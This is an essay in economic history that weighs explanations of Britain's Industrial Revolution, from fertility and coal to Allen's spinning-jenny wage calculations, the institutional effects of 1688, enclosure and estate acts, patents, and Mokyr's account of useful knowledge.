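Whether parents have more children or school fewer of them depends on how fast technology changes. If looms never change, a boy can learn to work one by watching his father, and school adds little to his pay. If new machines arrive every few years, what he learned by watching goes out of date, and an education that helps him learn the next machine is worth more. Parents then prefer two schooled children to four unschooled ones. Those children go on to improve technology faster, which raises the value of schooling again.

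Galor and Weil use this to connect three periods of history. At first, technology improves slowly and population growth prevents any lasting rise in income. Later, technology improves faster, and population growth absorbs only part of the gain. Finally, births fall and income per person rises quickly. Income growth can speed up even if land remains just as important. If land's share stays at 30 percent but population growth drops from 1.3 percent to zero, income growth in the first row of the table rises from 0.11 to 0.5 percent a year.

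Smaller families came too late to have started the Industrial Revolution. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, dates the worldwide fall in births from the end of the nineteenth century. Britain's population was growing quickly while the first factories spread, and England made elementary schooling compulsory only in 1880. The theory explains much better why incomes kept rising after 1870 than why they began to rise. To explain the beginning, Galor and Weil rely on a larger population producing more ideas, so they too must explain why it happened in Britain, which had only about 1 percent of the world's people.

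### Coal in place of woodland

Coal came into use early enough to help explain the Industrial Revolution. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley describes an older economy in which almost everything came from plants. Land supplied food, wool, timber, firewood and fodder for the horses that pulled ploughs and carts. Ironmasters who wanted more charcoal had to take land from sheep or wheat.

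Wrigley estimates that an acre of well-managed woodland yields about as much heat each year as a ton of coal. On that basis, replacing the coal mined in 1800 would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland, a third of England. By 1850 it would have taken about 48 million acres, one and a half times the area of the whole country. Even with more or cleverer ironmasters, Britain could not have made the iron of 1850 with charcoal from English woods. Coal removed this energy bottleneck, and steam engines then turned its heat into motion, although steam took decades to affect national output.

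This account is more convincing about why growth could continue than about why it began, since the coal had always been there. Londoners were already heating their homes with it around 1600, and China and Belgium had coalfields too. Wrigley himself regarded coal as necessary but not sufficient. Someone had to work out how to smelt iron with coke and build an engine, and he does not explain why the people who did so appeared in eighteenth-century Britain.

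### Allen on when a machine was worth inventing

Robert Allen argues that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines more profitable in Britain than elsewhere. He uses the steam engine to show the role of coal. Thomas Newcomen's early engines burned around 45 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, so they were profitable mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers improved the engines in use at the mines, and by the late nineteenth century good engines needed about 2 pounds and were profitable almost anywhere.

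His main example for wages is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, developed in the mid-1760s. A woman using a spinning wheel drew out the cotton with one hand while the wheel turned a single spindle to twist it. The jenny's one wheel turned a row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out the cotton in place of her hand. A spinning wheel cost about a shilling, or 12 pence (12d), and a jenny with 24 spindles about 70 shillings.

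Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, asks whether a woman who spun at home would have gained by buying one. The return on her money is the r that solves

J = sum over ten years of (w × S − m) / (1 + r)^t

J is the price of the jenny, w is a full day's pay, S is the number of days of work saved each year, m is the yearly cost of upkeep, and t is the year. He assumes she spins for 40 percent of a full day on 250 days a year, which comes to 100 full days. The jenny triples her speed, so the same amount of yarn takes 33 days and she saves 67.

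| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840d | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's pay for a full day | 6.25d | 9 sous |
| Price in days of pay | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved each year | 417d | 600 sous |
| Upkeep each year | 84d | 280 sous |
| Yearly gain | 333d | 320 sous |
| Return, percent a year | 38 | 2.5 |

Other investments paid about 15 percent, so a jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. Allen calculated a return of −5.2 percent for India, where he had to estimate the jenny's price. Actual use fits his calculations. Britain had about 20,070 jennies in 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories that received state aid, although its government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and encouraged people to copy it. Britain imported more raw cotton, but it still had about 14 times as many jennies per pound of cotton imported.

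Allen extends the argument from using machines to inventing them. Hargreaves spent about three years and no more than £500 perfecting the jenny, with money from a local merchant. The idea was simple, but nobody would have funded years of trial and error in a country where the machine would not sell. French engineers were inventive, and built an automatic loom and a steam tractor with government money, but neither was put to commercial use.

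The table complicates a theory based on wages. Two sous were worth about a penny, so a French jenny cost 1,400d, two-thirds more than an English one, while an English spinner earned only 39 percent more than a French one. The higher price of the French machine therefore explains more of the gap in returns than the lower French wage does. If English spinners had earned French wages, an English jenny would still have returned about 22 percent a year by Allen's formula. French jennies may have been expensive because few French craftsmen knew how to build them, in which case the calculation partly reflects British mechanical skill.

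### Whether the jenny paid in France as well

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object to the assumption that a spinner with a jenny produces no more yarn than before. Under that assumption, she would have spent half a year's earnings on a machine she used for 33 full days a year. If she instead works 100 days as before and sells three times as much yarn, the return rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France. On these figures the jenny was an excellent investment in both countries, so its price cannot explain why the French ignored it.

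Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, concedes that fixed hours are more realistic but says that the jenny was still profitable only in England once the calculation includes the other steps in making yarn. He estimates that cleaning, carding (combing the fibres into a loose strand), spinning and winding a pound of cotton by hand took about 2.07 days, including one day of spinning. Tripling the speed of spinning cuts the total to 1.40 days, so a woman who does every step produces only 48 percent more. With the wages and prices in the table, a jenny would return about 22 percent a year in England. In France, ten years of gains would cover only about half its price.

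This revision restores the contrast between the two countries, but it makes the result depend heavily on English wages. At a wage of 3.5d a day instead of 6.25d, an English jenny would not quite have paid for itself in ten years.

### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, estimate that most spinners earned only 3d to 4d a day. They base this on more than 2,500 records of pay from the 1570s to the 1810s, mostly from account books, and on evidence of how much spinners produced. Historians had generally accepted that a woman could spin a pound of fibre a day, but Humphries and Schneider put normal output at 2.1 to 2.5 pounds a week, depending on the fibre. In the cash book of Thomas Griggs, a cloth merchant, for example, a spinner named Widow Watson brought in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks, or about 2 pounds a week.

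Humphries and Schneider also found no jump in spinners' pay before the jenny. Average earnings were 3.7d a day in the 1750s and 3.2d in the 1760s. Allen's series, by contrast, had spinners earning 8d in 1750 and 12d in the early 1770s, a peak that coincided with the spinning inventions. Humphries and Schneider suggest that inventors had other motives, such as making more even yarn or getting more out of cheap child workers.

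Allen replies that these women worked short days. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40 percent of full time, and 40 percent of 8d is 3.2d, almost exactly what the account books show. Many of the records also come from workhouses and spinning schools, where one would expect slow workers. Allen also does not accept that low wages encouraged the jenny. Women worked both the wheel and the jenny, so the less they earned, the less money the machine saved.

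Allen is right that the account books seldom give hours, so they cannot be used to establish what a full day's work was worth. They also contain little about cotton, the first fibre spun by machine, which accounts for only 23 of the wage records that name a fibre. Allen therefore used an 1823 history by Richard Guest, which says that spinning a pound of cotton cost 9d in 1760. He divided this by the 8.3d a day that women earned as servants and concluded that a pound took 1.09 days. This calculation assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which is the point in dispute. His other new source, an American government survey of 1899, gives 1.15 days, but it relied partly on retired workers' memories of methods that had almost disappeared.

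Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, noticed that Guest also says how long the work took. Three adults prepared and spun 12 pounds of cotton in the 14 days that a weaver needed to use it. If half to two-thirds of them were spinning, each spinner produced about half a pound a day. Thomas Jefferson recorded a similar figure, 8 ounces of cotton, when he tested how much enslaved women could spin in all the daylight hours. Humphries and Schneider added 1,726 records to their collection and again found low pay with no rise that could explain the jenny. They also pointed out that Allen had dropped the 12d peak from his series without explaining why.

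Losing that peak weakens his account of the timing. His revised figures are level from 1750 until the late 1770s, so a rise in spinners' pay cannot explain why three major spinning inventions came in the fifteen years after 1764. His account of the place holds up better, because it needs only a difference in wages between countries. But the French wages he uses come from travellers and commentators of the kind that Humphries and Schneider found unreliable for England. Nobody can say how large the difference was until someone searches French account books as thoroughly.

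### Expensive workers or productive ones

Even if British wages were high, labour may not have been expensive. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda argue in *Precocious Albion* (2014) that British workers were better fed, taller and better trained than French workers, and so did more in a day. If an English spinner earned 39 percent more than a French one and also spun 39 percent more, a merchant would have paid the same to have a pound of yarn spun in either country, and would have had no extra reason to replace the English spinner with a machine.

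Allen defends his view that wages were high with some of the same facts. By the mid-eighteenth century, people of all classes in southern England ate wheat bread, and English men, at 169 to 172 centimetres, were among the tallest in the world. This is good evidence that the English lived well, but it fits both theories, because high pay lets workers buy good food, which makes them stronger. Part of the objection does not undermine Allen's calculation. A woman who buys her own jenny compares its price with what she can earn in a day. If she is quicker than a French spinner on the jenny as well as on the wheel, she gets more yarn from the same machine.

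Comparisons within England fit Allen's argument less well. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda find that the textile industry grew most in counties where wages had been low in the 1760s and mechanical skills were plentiful, and that being close to coal made little difference. If high wages drove inventors to save labour, the machines should have spread first in the south, around London, but they spread in Lancashire instead. Wages there could still have been high compared with France or India, so the finding does not refute Allen's international comparison, but it suggests that mechanisation was limited more by the supply of skilled mechanics than by the incentive to save labour.

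The history of spinning machines supports the same conclusion. Lewis Paul and John Wyatt reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 in the 1740s trying to spin cotton with rollers, and failed. A generation later, Richard Arkwright succeeded with rollers after his backers had spent about £13,000. The prospect of profit was evidently strong enough in the 1740s to attract a fortune, but it did not produce a working machine. Gragnolati and colleagues similarly conclude that demand for an invention may be necessary but not sufficient.

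Mobs broke into Hargreaves's premises and smashed his spinning jennies more than once. When he tried to enforce his patent in 1770, his attorney told him he would lose because he had already sold some of the machines. Allen counts this against the view that secure property rights made Britain inventive.

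## The view that political and legal institutions came first

Economists who put institutions first argue that people invent and invest only where rulers cannot seize the gains and established interests cannot block the work. Richard Arkwright's backers, for example, would hardly have put £13,000 into spinning machines if they had expected the king to take the mill once it made money.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the fear of seizure can matter. Suppose a mill earns a steady profit until the year a ruler takes it, and q is the chance of that happening in any year. If r is the interest rate, then

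value of the mill = yearly profit × (1 − q) / (r + q)

A mill that earns £150 a year is worth £3,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent if there is no risk of seizure. With a 10 percent chance of seizure each year, it is worth only £900. If it costs £1,000 to build, nobody will build it, even if good machines are available.

### How the settlement of 1688 bound the Crown

North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that England removed much of this fear through the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. Earlier Stuart kings were short of money and often broke their word to get it. In 1617 James I made Londoners lend him nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal. The Crown later cut the rate to 8 percent and repaid the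 loan only in 1628. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Judges could offer little protection because the king could dismiss them.

Kings had some reason to keep their promises to lenders, since they would need to borrow again. But a king who might lose his throne in a war cared more about getting money now than about whether he could borrow in ten years. North and Weingast conclude that a king's concern for his reputation was not enough, and that lenders needed rules he could not change alone.

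After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or alter the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent him money. He could no longer make law by proclamation or dismiss judges at will. Parliament had already removed two kings, so he had to take seriously the threat that it would remove him too. Parliament's own power to seize wealth was limited because it could spend money only on what the Crown proposed, and the courts were now independent of both. In 1694 a group of lenders to the government formed the Bank of England. Because the Crown's new loans went through the Bank, a king who defaulted on old debts would have cut off his own supply of credit.

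Government borrowing then rose enormously.

| Year | Government spending, £ million | Government debt, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | about 1 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

The government's interest rate fell as it borrowed more, although heavier borrowing usually raises rates. It paid 14 percent on its first long-term loan in 1693, 8 percent in 1698, 5 percent in 1721 and 3 percent in 1731. This is about the fall we would expect if lenders had stopped worrying about default. A lender who can safely earn 4 percent elsewhere and sees a 10 percent chance of losing everything within the year must charge 15.6 percent to earn as much on average (0.9 × 1.156 = 1.04).

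These figures are strong evidence that people came to trust the government with their money. But the government spent most of what it borrowed on wars with France, and lenders could trust the Treasury without mill owners trusting that they would keep their mills.

### Whether private property became safer

Gregory Clark looked for the same change in dealings between private people. Land that earns £5 a year sells for £100 if buyers accept a 5 percent return, but for only £50 if they fear confiscation and want 10 percent. If the revolution of 1688 made property safer, land prices should have risen relative to rents, and private borrowers should have paid lower interest. Clark found no such shift after 1688 and concluded that private property in England had already been secure for generations.

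North and Weingast admitted that they could not properly test the effect on private owners, because figures from before 1688 hardly existed. They pointed instead to the growth of finance. London had about 25 banks in the 1720s and 70 by 1800, and yearly trade in short-dated securities rose from £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. This growth is only loosely linked to the cotton mills. There were no more than a dozen banks outside London in 1750, and banks came late to the north-west, where merchants passed around written promises to pay instead.

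Both sides may be right about different kinds of property. Farmland had long been safe, but property that depended on the state's promises, such as government loans and licences to collect tolls, was not. Bogart (2007) studied the rights that the Crown and Parliament granted to people who improved roads and rivers between 1600 and 1750. The Crown and Parliament still cancelled or reduced such rights after 1688, but less often and less arbitrarily. On this reading, the Revolution made the government more reliable, a smaller achievement than making property secure.

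Deirdre McCloskey takes the objection much further in *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment*. Ancient Rome had good property rights but no industrial revolution. She writes that explaining modern growth by secure property is like explaining a barn fire by the oxygen in the air. *1688 and All That* likewise dates reasonably secure property in England from the thirteenth century. Security that had existed for 500 years cannot by itself explain a change around 1760, but it may still have been necessary for that change, as oxygen is for a fire.

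The timing also fits poorly with North and Weingast's argument. On Broadberry's figures, income per person grew about four times as fast in the half-century before 1700 as in the half-century after. Any effect the Glorious Revolution had on growth took two generations to appear in people's incomes.

### Atlantic trade and the merchants who opposed the king

In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) explain why only some countries limited the power of their kings. They argue that trade across the Atlantic, including the slave trade and colonial plantations, created merchants rich enough to stand up to the king, but only where the king was already too weak to keep the trade for himself. In England, individuals and small partnerships carried out most of the trade, whereas in Spain and Portugal the Crown controlled it, so the profits made the ruler stronger.

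Western Europe's trade in goods with the rest of the world came to less than 4 percent of its output before 1800, too little to have enriched Europe directly. But the profits were large enough to pay for a rebellion. In the early seventeenth century, someone with £10,000 was very rich, and the Earl of Warwick earned at least £50,000 in one year from privateering (raiding enemy ships with a government's permission). He later used his money and his experience of naval warfare against Charles I. Merchants may have given William of Orange around £800,000 in 1688, enough to pay for a sizeable army.

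To test the idea, Acemoglu and his co-authors used the share of people living in towns as a stand-in for income, in 24 European countries at eight dates between 1300 and 1850. They compared the five countries that traded most across the Atlantic (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) with the others. In simplified form, their equation is

urban share = country's usual level + level common to all countries that year + β × (1 for an Atlantic trader, 0 otherwise)

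with a separate β for each date from 1500. It measures how much more the traders' towns had grown than everyone else's since the Middle Ages. In 1500 β was too small to distinguish from zero, which is reassuring because the Atlantic trade had barely begun. By 1850 it was 8.5 percentage points, or 4.3 points with Britain left out. Income per person grew about 31 percent more in the trading countries between 1500 and 1820, although Acemoglu and his co-authors call the income figures "no more than educated guesses".

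They then asked whether the benefit depended on how constrained a country's ruler had been at the start. They scored each country from 1, for a ruler with no regular limits, to 7, for one who answered to others in most matters. The Netherlands scored about 3 around 1500. Their estimate of its advantage over a trading country that scored 1 is

0.021 × (3 − 1) × 3.74 = 0.157

where 3.74 is the growth in the logarithm of Atlantic trade between 1500 and 1800. The Dutch urban share should therefore have grown 15.7 percentage points more. With this term in the equation, Atlantic trade no longer helped countries whose rulers had started out unconstrained.

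This striking pattern rests mainly on differences among five countries. Acemoglu and his co-authors also assigned the pre-1800 scores themselves, using a historical encyclopedia and already knowing which countries had succeeded. The largest estimate is for 1850, when Britain's urban population already included the factory towns whose growth needs explaining. In 1750 the traders' lead was only 3.2 points, too small to rule out chance.

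The order of events is also unclear. If trade improved institutions and institutions then produced growth, the scores should have risen before the towns grew. Yet the trading countries' scores had improved only about 0.3 points more than other countries' by 1750, compared with 2.1 points by 1800. When the test uses the length of a country's Atlantic coast instead of the list of five traders, the improvement appears by 1700. The study gives good reason to think that trade and limits on rulers strengthened each other, but it can't show how much of the growth came from the limits.

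### Acts of Parliament that rearranged property

In *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (Works in Progress, 2026), economic historian Kara Dimitruk and magazine editor Ben Southwood argue, contrary to the usual view, that Europe's property rights held back growth because they were too strong. Too many people could veto changes in land use, even those that would have benefited nearly everyone. After 1688 England had a Parliament of landowners that met every year and could override the few who held out.

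In many villages each farmer worked narrow strips scattered across large shared fields. A farmer who wanted to grow clover or turnips, which restored the soil without leaving it idle for a year, could not keep his neighbours' animals from eating them. Enclosure replaced the strips with separate farms, but changing the use of common land had required every landowner's agreement. If a village has 20 owners and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. The chance that at least 16 of them, or 80 percent, agree is more than 99 percent. Parliament was accepting 90 percent of owners' support as enough for enclosure by the 1740s, and 80 percent by the 1750s. It passed 3,682 enclosure acts between 1600 and 1815, almost all of them after the Glorious Revolution. Some villagers lost their rights to common land without proper compensation.

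Inheritance caused a similar problem on large estates. Bogart and Richardson (2010), in *Property Rights and Parliament in Industrializing Britain*, explain that families tied up between a quarter and three quarters of England's land in "strict settlements", which stopped the current holder from selling it, mortgaging it or granting long leases. The holder could undo the arrangement only with the help of an heir who had come of age. In 1697 Zenobia Hough had a buyer for her property near Manchester, but the settlement put it under the management of her husband, who had been missing for 14 years, so she petitioned Parliament for permission to sell. Between 1689 and 1830 Parliament passed 3,233 acts to free particular estates, which families used to build docks, dig canals and develop much of central London.

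A third group of acts created organisations to build roads, canals and other public works. Parishes had maintained the roads with local labour, and travellers used them for free, so nobody gained by improving a road for strangers. A turnpike act let a group of local people take over a road, borrow money to repair it and repay the lenders from tolls. If a landowner in the way refused to sell, a commission could set a fair price and compel the sale. On the Rhine, by contrast, timber merchants complained of around twenty separate tolls. Each toll owner charged as much as possible and gained little by improving one short stretch of the river.

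Dimitruk and Southwood give these figures for the results in Britain:

| | Around 1700 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on main roads, miles an hour | 1.5 in winter, 2.3 in summer | 8 by 1820 |
| Road freight, shillings per ton-mile in 1700 prices | 1.2 | 0.7 by 1800 |
| Navigable rivers, miles | 850 | 1,600 by 1750 |

Water transport mattered most for heavy goods. Carrying a ton of coal 30 miles cost 36 shillings by road in 1700 but less than 4 shillings on a navigable river. The Bridgewater canals later halved the cost of coal in Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade. Coal freed Britain from relying on its woodlands for fuel, but it was of little use to a mill until it could be delivered cheaply. The institutional account helps explain how cheap delivery became possible, which the energy account leaves out.

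There is fair evidence that the Glorious Revolution itself made a difference. Earlier kings had often sent Parliament home before it could finish its business. Parliament passed about 25 acts a session between 1660 and 1689, 50 to 75 in the decades after the Revolution, and eventually 200. Dimitruk's *The Glorious Revolution and Access to Parliament* found that the share of estate bills from gentry rather than aristocratic families rose by 14 to 27 percentage points after the Revolution, mainly because families could now rely on Parliament to sit. Bogart's *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?* (2010) found that investment in roads and rivers jumped in the mid-1690s, even after allowing for other causes.

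But Dimitruk and Southwood exaggerate when they write that the Revolution swept away the vetoes. Officials in Bristol opposed a bill to improve the River Avon because it might "interrupt their ancient rights" (Bogart 2017). Party connections slowed river improvements well into the eighteenth century, according to the Economic History Society's *When political interests block new infrastructures* (2017). Dimitruk and Southwood also credit the Revolution with a fall in farming's share of the workforce from 50 to 30 percent, but they measure that fall from 1600, almost ninety years before the Revolution.

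It is harder to tell whether the acts produced growth or followed it. Bogart and Richardson (2009) found that estate acts clustered around London and in industrialising Lancashire. Acts would do the most good in these places, but growing towns would also make people there ask for them. In a later study, they compared yearly changes in the number of acts with changes in foreign trade and interest rates. To be sure that trade was affecting Parliament and not the reverse, they used tree-ring widths, which record the weather that made harvests good or bad in Britain and its trading partners. Better trade led to more acts. They confirmed the result by using acts that went through the same procedures but did not concern property as a comparison group.

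Bogart and Richardson take this as a sign of a healthy system, in which people who had a use for new rights could get them quickly and cheaply. They are right, and few governments on the continent could have done the same. But the test measures how the economy affected Parliament, so it can't show how much the acts added to output. Bogart and Richardson conclude only that the acts "may have accelerated" Britain's growth.

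### Patents and what inventors earned

Patents are the part of the law that should most directly encourage people to invent, whereas roads and fields help people use inventions. The Stuarts had raised money by selling patents over existing trades such as soap and starch, and in 1624 Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies to stop them. Kings found ways around it for a time. The statute also let inventors claim up to fourteen years' protection for something new.

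Few people could afford a patent. Until Parliament reformed the system in 1852, a patent for England cost around £100 in fees, and one that also covered Scotland and Ireland cost more than £300. At the 6.25d that Allen gives for a full day's spinning, £100 was 3,840 days' pay, or more than twelve years' work. Most inventors evidently did without patents. The economist Petra Moser studied the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London and found that only about one in nine British exhibits had a patent. Those exhibits ranged from the trivial to the important. The famous textile inventors used patents more often, although Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule, which made finer yarn than the jenny.

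The inventors who paid for patents often got little in return. Weavers used John Kay's flying shuttle without paying him, and he spent heavily on lawsuits. Hargreaves could not enforce his patent on the jenny. Edmund Cartwright lost money on his power loom, though Parliament eventually voted him £10,000 in recognition and gave Crompton £5,000. Arkwright became extremely rich, but a court cancelled his main patents in 1785, and much of his fortune came from spinning cotton in his own mills.

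James Watt's steam engine is the best example of a patent encouraging invention. Parliament extended the patent to 1800, which gave his partner Matthew Boulton good reason to pay for years of costly development. Inventors' low average earnings do not prove that patents were useless, because a few large prizes can attract many people, as a lottery does. But low earnings make it unlikely that patents account for much of the rise in inventors' share of output that Jones needed in his simulation. Arkwright benefited more from the legal right to own a mill than from the right to own his inventions.

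### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch had many of Britain's institutions before Britain did. They rebelled against their Habsburg king in the 1570s, and merchants dominated the republic that followed. After 1600, interest rates there fell to about a third of their earlier level. Before the Glorious Revolution, when the English Crown was paying between 6 and 30 percent for small short-term loans, Holland could borrow £5 million long-term at 4 percent. Most of the Dutch lived in towns and worked in industry or commerce. Yet their economy was relatively stagnant for more than a century after about 1680, and the cotton mills and steam engines came from Britain.

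Acemoglu and his co-authors count the Netherlands as a success alongside Britain. That is fair if the aim is to explain why Atlantic Europe became richer than the rest of the continent by 1800, but it doesn't help explain why factories appeared in Lancashire. If a constrained government, powerful merchants and cheap credit had been enough, the Industrial Revolution should have begun in Amsterdam. McCloskey's argument has a similar problem, because she holds that the liberal ideas she considers decisive reached the Netherlands before Britain.

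Defenders of the institutional view can reply that the Dutch never had an equivalent of the British Parliament, and that any one province could block a major decision. This would fit Dimitruk and Southwood's argument about vetoes, but those vetoes had not stopped Dutch towns from building a fine network of barge canals in the seventeenth century. Defenders can also reply, more simply, that the Republic was small and had little coal. That may well be true, but it implies that good institutions were not enough on their own.

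### A condition, a cause of timing or a result of growth

North and Weingast made a weaker claim than many of their readers have. They call the ability to make secure contracts "one necessary condition" of a modern economy. They grant that English common law might have restrained the Stuarts even without a revolution, though they think success would then have come more slowly. The history of transport supports this weaker claim. Manchester could not have run its mills on coal carried by packhorse, and no canal company could have brought coal by water without the power to cross other people's land.

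The evidence that institutions determined when the Industrial Revolution began is much weaker. The Glorious Revolution came about seventy years earlier, private interest rates did not respond to it, and the Dutch had similar advantages a century before Britain but did not industrialise. Parliament's growing willingness to override a few objectors fits the dates better, since it became pronounced only in the 1740s and 1750s. But Parliament was then responding to people who already had profitable projects to build.

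To that extent, institutions were also a result of growth. Trade paid for the merchants' resistance to the Crown, and later trade booms brought more petitions to Parliament. Each canal then made further trade cheaper, so institutions and growth reinforced each other. This helps explain why machines spread quickly in Britain once they worked, but it explains less well why they worked. Paul and Wyatt had failed to spin cotton with rollers in the 1740s under the same constitution and patent law as Arkwright, who later succeeded.

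## The view that culture and useful knowledge made progress last

Arkwright's success in spinning with rollers was not enough to start lasting growth. Medieval Europeans had invented the mechanical clock and later learned to cast iron, but stagnation followed both times. Joel Mokyr asks why eighteenth-century invention did not stall in the same way. He argues that Europeans had begun to understand why their techniques worked, and that a culture that valued and shared this understanding kept new inventions coming.

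In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) argued that other sources of growth (investment, trade and better institutions) run out. Suppose transport makes up 10 percent of the price of cloth. Canals that halve the cost of transport make cloth 5 percent cheaper. Halving the cost again saves only another 2.5 percent of the original price, and even free transport could never save more than 10 percent. Mokyr accepts that inventors may make the easiest discoveries first, but replies that science helps them reach harder ones, in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes from the published lecture.

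Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. The Nobel Prize's background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), draws three conditions from his work: a flow of useful knowledge, craftsmen and engineers able to turn designs into products, and a society that lets new methods displace old ones. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical model of how new products drive out old ones. The committee's citation credits all three winners with having explained innovation-driven growth. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) objects that this overstates their work, since economists still cannot tell a rich country how to raise its annual growth rate by even half a percentage point.

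### Knowing how and knowing why

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe for dyeing cloth. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how nature behaves, and therefore why the recipe works. It includes science and simple facts, such as which clays survive a hot kiln.

People can find a good technique without knowing why it works. Mokyr (2004), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Its craftsmen made many fine inventions through luck and patient trial. But without knowing why a technique works, people cannot easily tell which changes will improve it, and they waste years on impossible projects such as perpetual-motion machines. They may also fail to persuade others. In the nineteenth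 century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel committee thinks doctors might have listened sooner if he could have proved that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

Each kind of knowledge can also lead to more of the other. Once scientists discovered the role of nitrogen in soil, chemists could develop synthetic fertilisers, as *When knowledge was spread around, so was prosperity* recounts. In the other direction, a new machine may give scientists something to explain, or an instrument to observe with. Mokyr calls this a feedback loop. Suppose each discovery about nature leads on average to *a* new techniques, and each technique leads to *b* new discoveries. One discovery then produces a total of

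1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …

discoveries, counting itself. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is 1.33 and the burst of progress soon ends. If both are 0.9, the total is 5.3. If both are 1.1, the sum has no limit, and one discovery leads to another for as long as the links hold.

This formula, which Mokyr does not use, illustrates how a moderate improvement in the links between science and craft could turn occasional bursts of invention into a steady flow. The links might strengthen if the population grew, because more people would see each discovery, or if the same number of people became better informed.

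The same idea applies to Jones's equation, in which the exponent φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Jones keeps φ constant throughout history, but on Mokyr's account it should rise once people know why their techniques work. With constant research effort, doubling the stock of ideas halves the growth rate if φ is 0, but reduces it by only 13 percent if φ is 0.8. An increase in research effort would therefore have had a more lasting effect on growth in 1800 than in 1500.

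### From air pressure to the steam engine

Mokyr's best-known example of the loop is the steam engine. In 1643 the Italian scientist Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere exerts pressure. The German Otto von Guericke later invented the vacuum pump. In the 1690s the French physicist Denis Papin built the first workable model of an engine that used air pressure, and in 1712 Thomas Newcomen had a full-sized one running near Dudley Castle in the English Midlands.

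In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder below a piston. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the air above pushed the piston down. The atmosphere presses on every square metre with a force of about 10 tonnes, so with a perfect vacuum it would push a piston half a metre across with about 2 tonnes. Someone who thought air weighed nothing would have had no reason to build a machine that condensed steam under a piston. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, finds it hard to see how Newcomen could have succeeded without the earlier experiments.

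The steam engine then helped science. Sadi Carnot watched one running and in 1824 published an essay on steam power that pioneered thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. The French ignored it at first, but British builders of very large engines, such as William Fairbairn in Manchester, took more interest. Better instruments helped science too. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens that removed the blurring and false colours of earlier ones. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped them establish the germ theory of disease that Semmelweis had needed.

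Steam engines required some science, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Newcomen needed to know that air has weight and that a vacuum is possible, but he did not need a theory of heat. Physicists did not properly understand steam engines until the middle of the nineteenth century, almost 150 years after Newcomen's, and by then Watt and others had greatly reduced the coal they burned. Mokyr claims only that inventors needed enough understanding to know what to try next, an amount that varied from one trade to another.

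### Why knowledge spread in Europe

Romer assumed that every researcher could draw on all existing knowledge for free. But people must find out whether anyone knows the answer to their question, find that person or book, pay for the information and check that it is right. Mokyr calls these access costs. Suppose a millwright would gain £10 from knowing the best shape for a waterwheel. He would guess rather than spend £15 on a journey to consult an expert, but he would buy a £1 book that had the answer. Printing, technical drawings, shared mathematical symbols and skilled workers who moved from town to town all lowered access costs.

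Scholars also began to publish what they knew. They belonged to the Republic of Letters, a network across Europe whose members wrote to one another and judged one another's work. Princes and universities wanted to employ famous scholars, and a scholar could become famous only by making his discoveries public. The economic historian Voth, in *Culture and the Great Escape*, compares the system to a tournament, in which a few large prizes attract many people who know they will probably lose. Scholars wanted a reputation and a secure income, and the spread of knowledge was a side effect.

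Political division protected people whose ideas offended the authorities. If a single ruler has a 90 percent chance of suppressing an idea, it survives one time in ten. If ten rulers decide independently, each with the same 90 percent chance of suppressing it, the chance that at least one will tolerate it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, and printers in that state can then supply the others. The Catholic Church's list of banned books, begun in 1559, eventually included works by the astronomer Johannes Kepler and the philosopher Immanuel Kant, but the Church could not stop Protestant states from printing them. Heretics could also flee to another state, though the same division burdened merchants on the Rhine with some twenty tolls.

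India and the Middle East were also divided for long periods, so Mokyr adds a shared culture as a second condition. Educated Europeans read Latin, knew the same classical authors and were mostly Christian, so a scholar who fled one state could find readers and work in another. Division also led to frequent wars. By Mokyr's count, Europe had only 60 or 70 years between 1500 and 2000 without a conflict that killed more than a thousand people a year.

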